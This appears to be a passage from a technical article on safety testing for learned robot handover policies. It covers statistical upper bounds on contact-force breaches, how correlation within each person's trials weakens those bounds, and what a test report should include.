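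Participants also need to behave in unexpected ways. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a four-legged robot played an attacking and defending game against a person who used strategies that were not in the policies' training. Two comparison policies stayed safe in only 30 to 60 per cent of attacking trials. A policy trained with CPO, one of the constrained methods tested on the palm handover, broke the safety rules in every attacking trial. A competitive game is harsher than factory work, but these results show that tests with cautious, helpful volunteers may miss such failures.

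### What 360 trials without a breach prove

Suppose a policy exceeds the limit in a share $p$ of handovers, and the handovers are independent. The probability of $n$ handovers without a breach is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For the 360 palm handovers by Mulkana and colleagues, the bound is 0.83 per cent. At this rate, a robot that made 1,000 handovers a day would exceed the limit about eight times daily.

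But only twelve people took part, with 30 handovers each. If one person in ten holds a hand in a way that causes a breach, 30 handovers with someone else will not reveal it. For the share of people who would experience a breach in 30 handovers, $n$ is 12 and the bound is 22 per cent. Lowering the bound to 5 per cent would take 59 people without a breach, and 1 per cent would take 299.

The bound on the breach rate itself lies between these figures if one person's handovers resemble each other. A common approximation divides the total number of trials by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between the same person's trials.

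| Correlation $\rho$ | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on breach rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 92 | 3.2% |
| 0.3 | 37 | 7.8% |
| 1 | 12 | 22% |

Trials without a breach cannot show which row applies, so a report should give the number of trials and the number of people. Adding people improves the evidence more than running more trials with the same people.

All the measured forces were below 10 newtons, but the same bound applies to exceeding 10 newtons as to exceeding 140, because counting breaches ignores how far the forces were from the limit. A designer could fit a curve to the measured peaks and extrapolate, but a curve based on gentle touches gives little information about a rare event such as a hand trapped on a workbench. The bounds also apply only to similar people and conditions, including the speed cap and the participants' caution.

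### Why changes void earlier results

Kovincic and colleagues note that any change to a collaborative workspace requires a new assessment and new measurements. Retraining the policy does too. Measurements taken during the strongest movement the safety functions allow can remain valid, but only if they covered every posture and robot part the new policy might use.

A new tool changes the contact area and therefore the pressure, while a new payload changes the effective mass and the stopping distance. By the standard's method, adding 3 kilograms to a Panda arm moving at 0.21 metres per second raises the predicted force on a clamped hand from 135 to 168 newtons. DGUV also lists worn joints and brakes, crashes and repairs as reasons contact forces may change, and recommends yearly inspections.

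Kirschner and colleagues needed about 0.87 hours to find a safe speed for one position and one body part, excluding pressure measurements. At that rate, three positions and two body parts would take 5.2 hours. Checking a learned policy at 20 positions for two body parts would take about 35 hours after each retraining, so a designer has good reason to retrain rarely and to finish the simulated tests first.

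### What to report and when to go back

A report on the tests should state:

- the policy version, tool, payload and safety settings
- the contact limits and the edition of the standard they come from
- the body regions and robot parts that the tests covered, and those they left out
- the source of the force readings, their sampling rate and any filtering
- the full distribution of peak forces, pressures and contact durations for each region, including the number of attempts without contact
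- every contact that the cost function did not count
- how often the filter intervened, and what the policy had proposed
- the number of people and of trials per person, and every breach

The edition matters because the rules in Europe have just changed. The European version of the 2025 standard has given a presumption of conformity under the Machinery Directive since 7 September 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions. Pagliarani and colleagues would add the smallest safety margin in each trial, the time the robot took to return to a safe state, and the trials in which it never did.

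Before testing, the designer should also decide which results require a return to an earlier step. The 20 per cent in this table is illustrative.

| Finding | Return to |
|---|---|
| A plausible simulated movement leads to a load ratio above 1 | Training, with similar movements added |
| A harmful contact adds nothing to the cost | The cost function, then training |
| A measured peak is over 20% above the simulated one | Simulator calibration, then training |
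| The strongest movement the safety functions allow exceeds a limit | Safety settings or tool design |
| A person feels pain, a force exceeds its limit, or the filter intervenes more often than agreed | The worst-case search, starting from that person's recorded movement |
| The policy, tool, payload or safety settings change | Replay in the second simulator |

A series of trials with people should end at once if a contact exceeds the limit or causes pain. After any return to an earlier stage, the designer has to repeat all the later tests and include the failed series in the report. Otherwise, a policy can pass by chance simply because enough series were run. If a designer tested 14 policies that each exceeded the limit in 0.83 per cent of handovers, there would be about an even chance that at least one completed 360 handovers without a breach.
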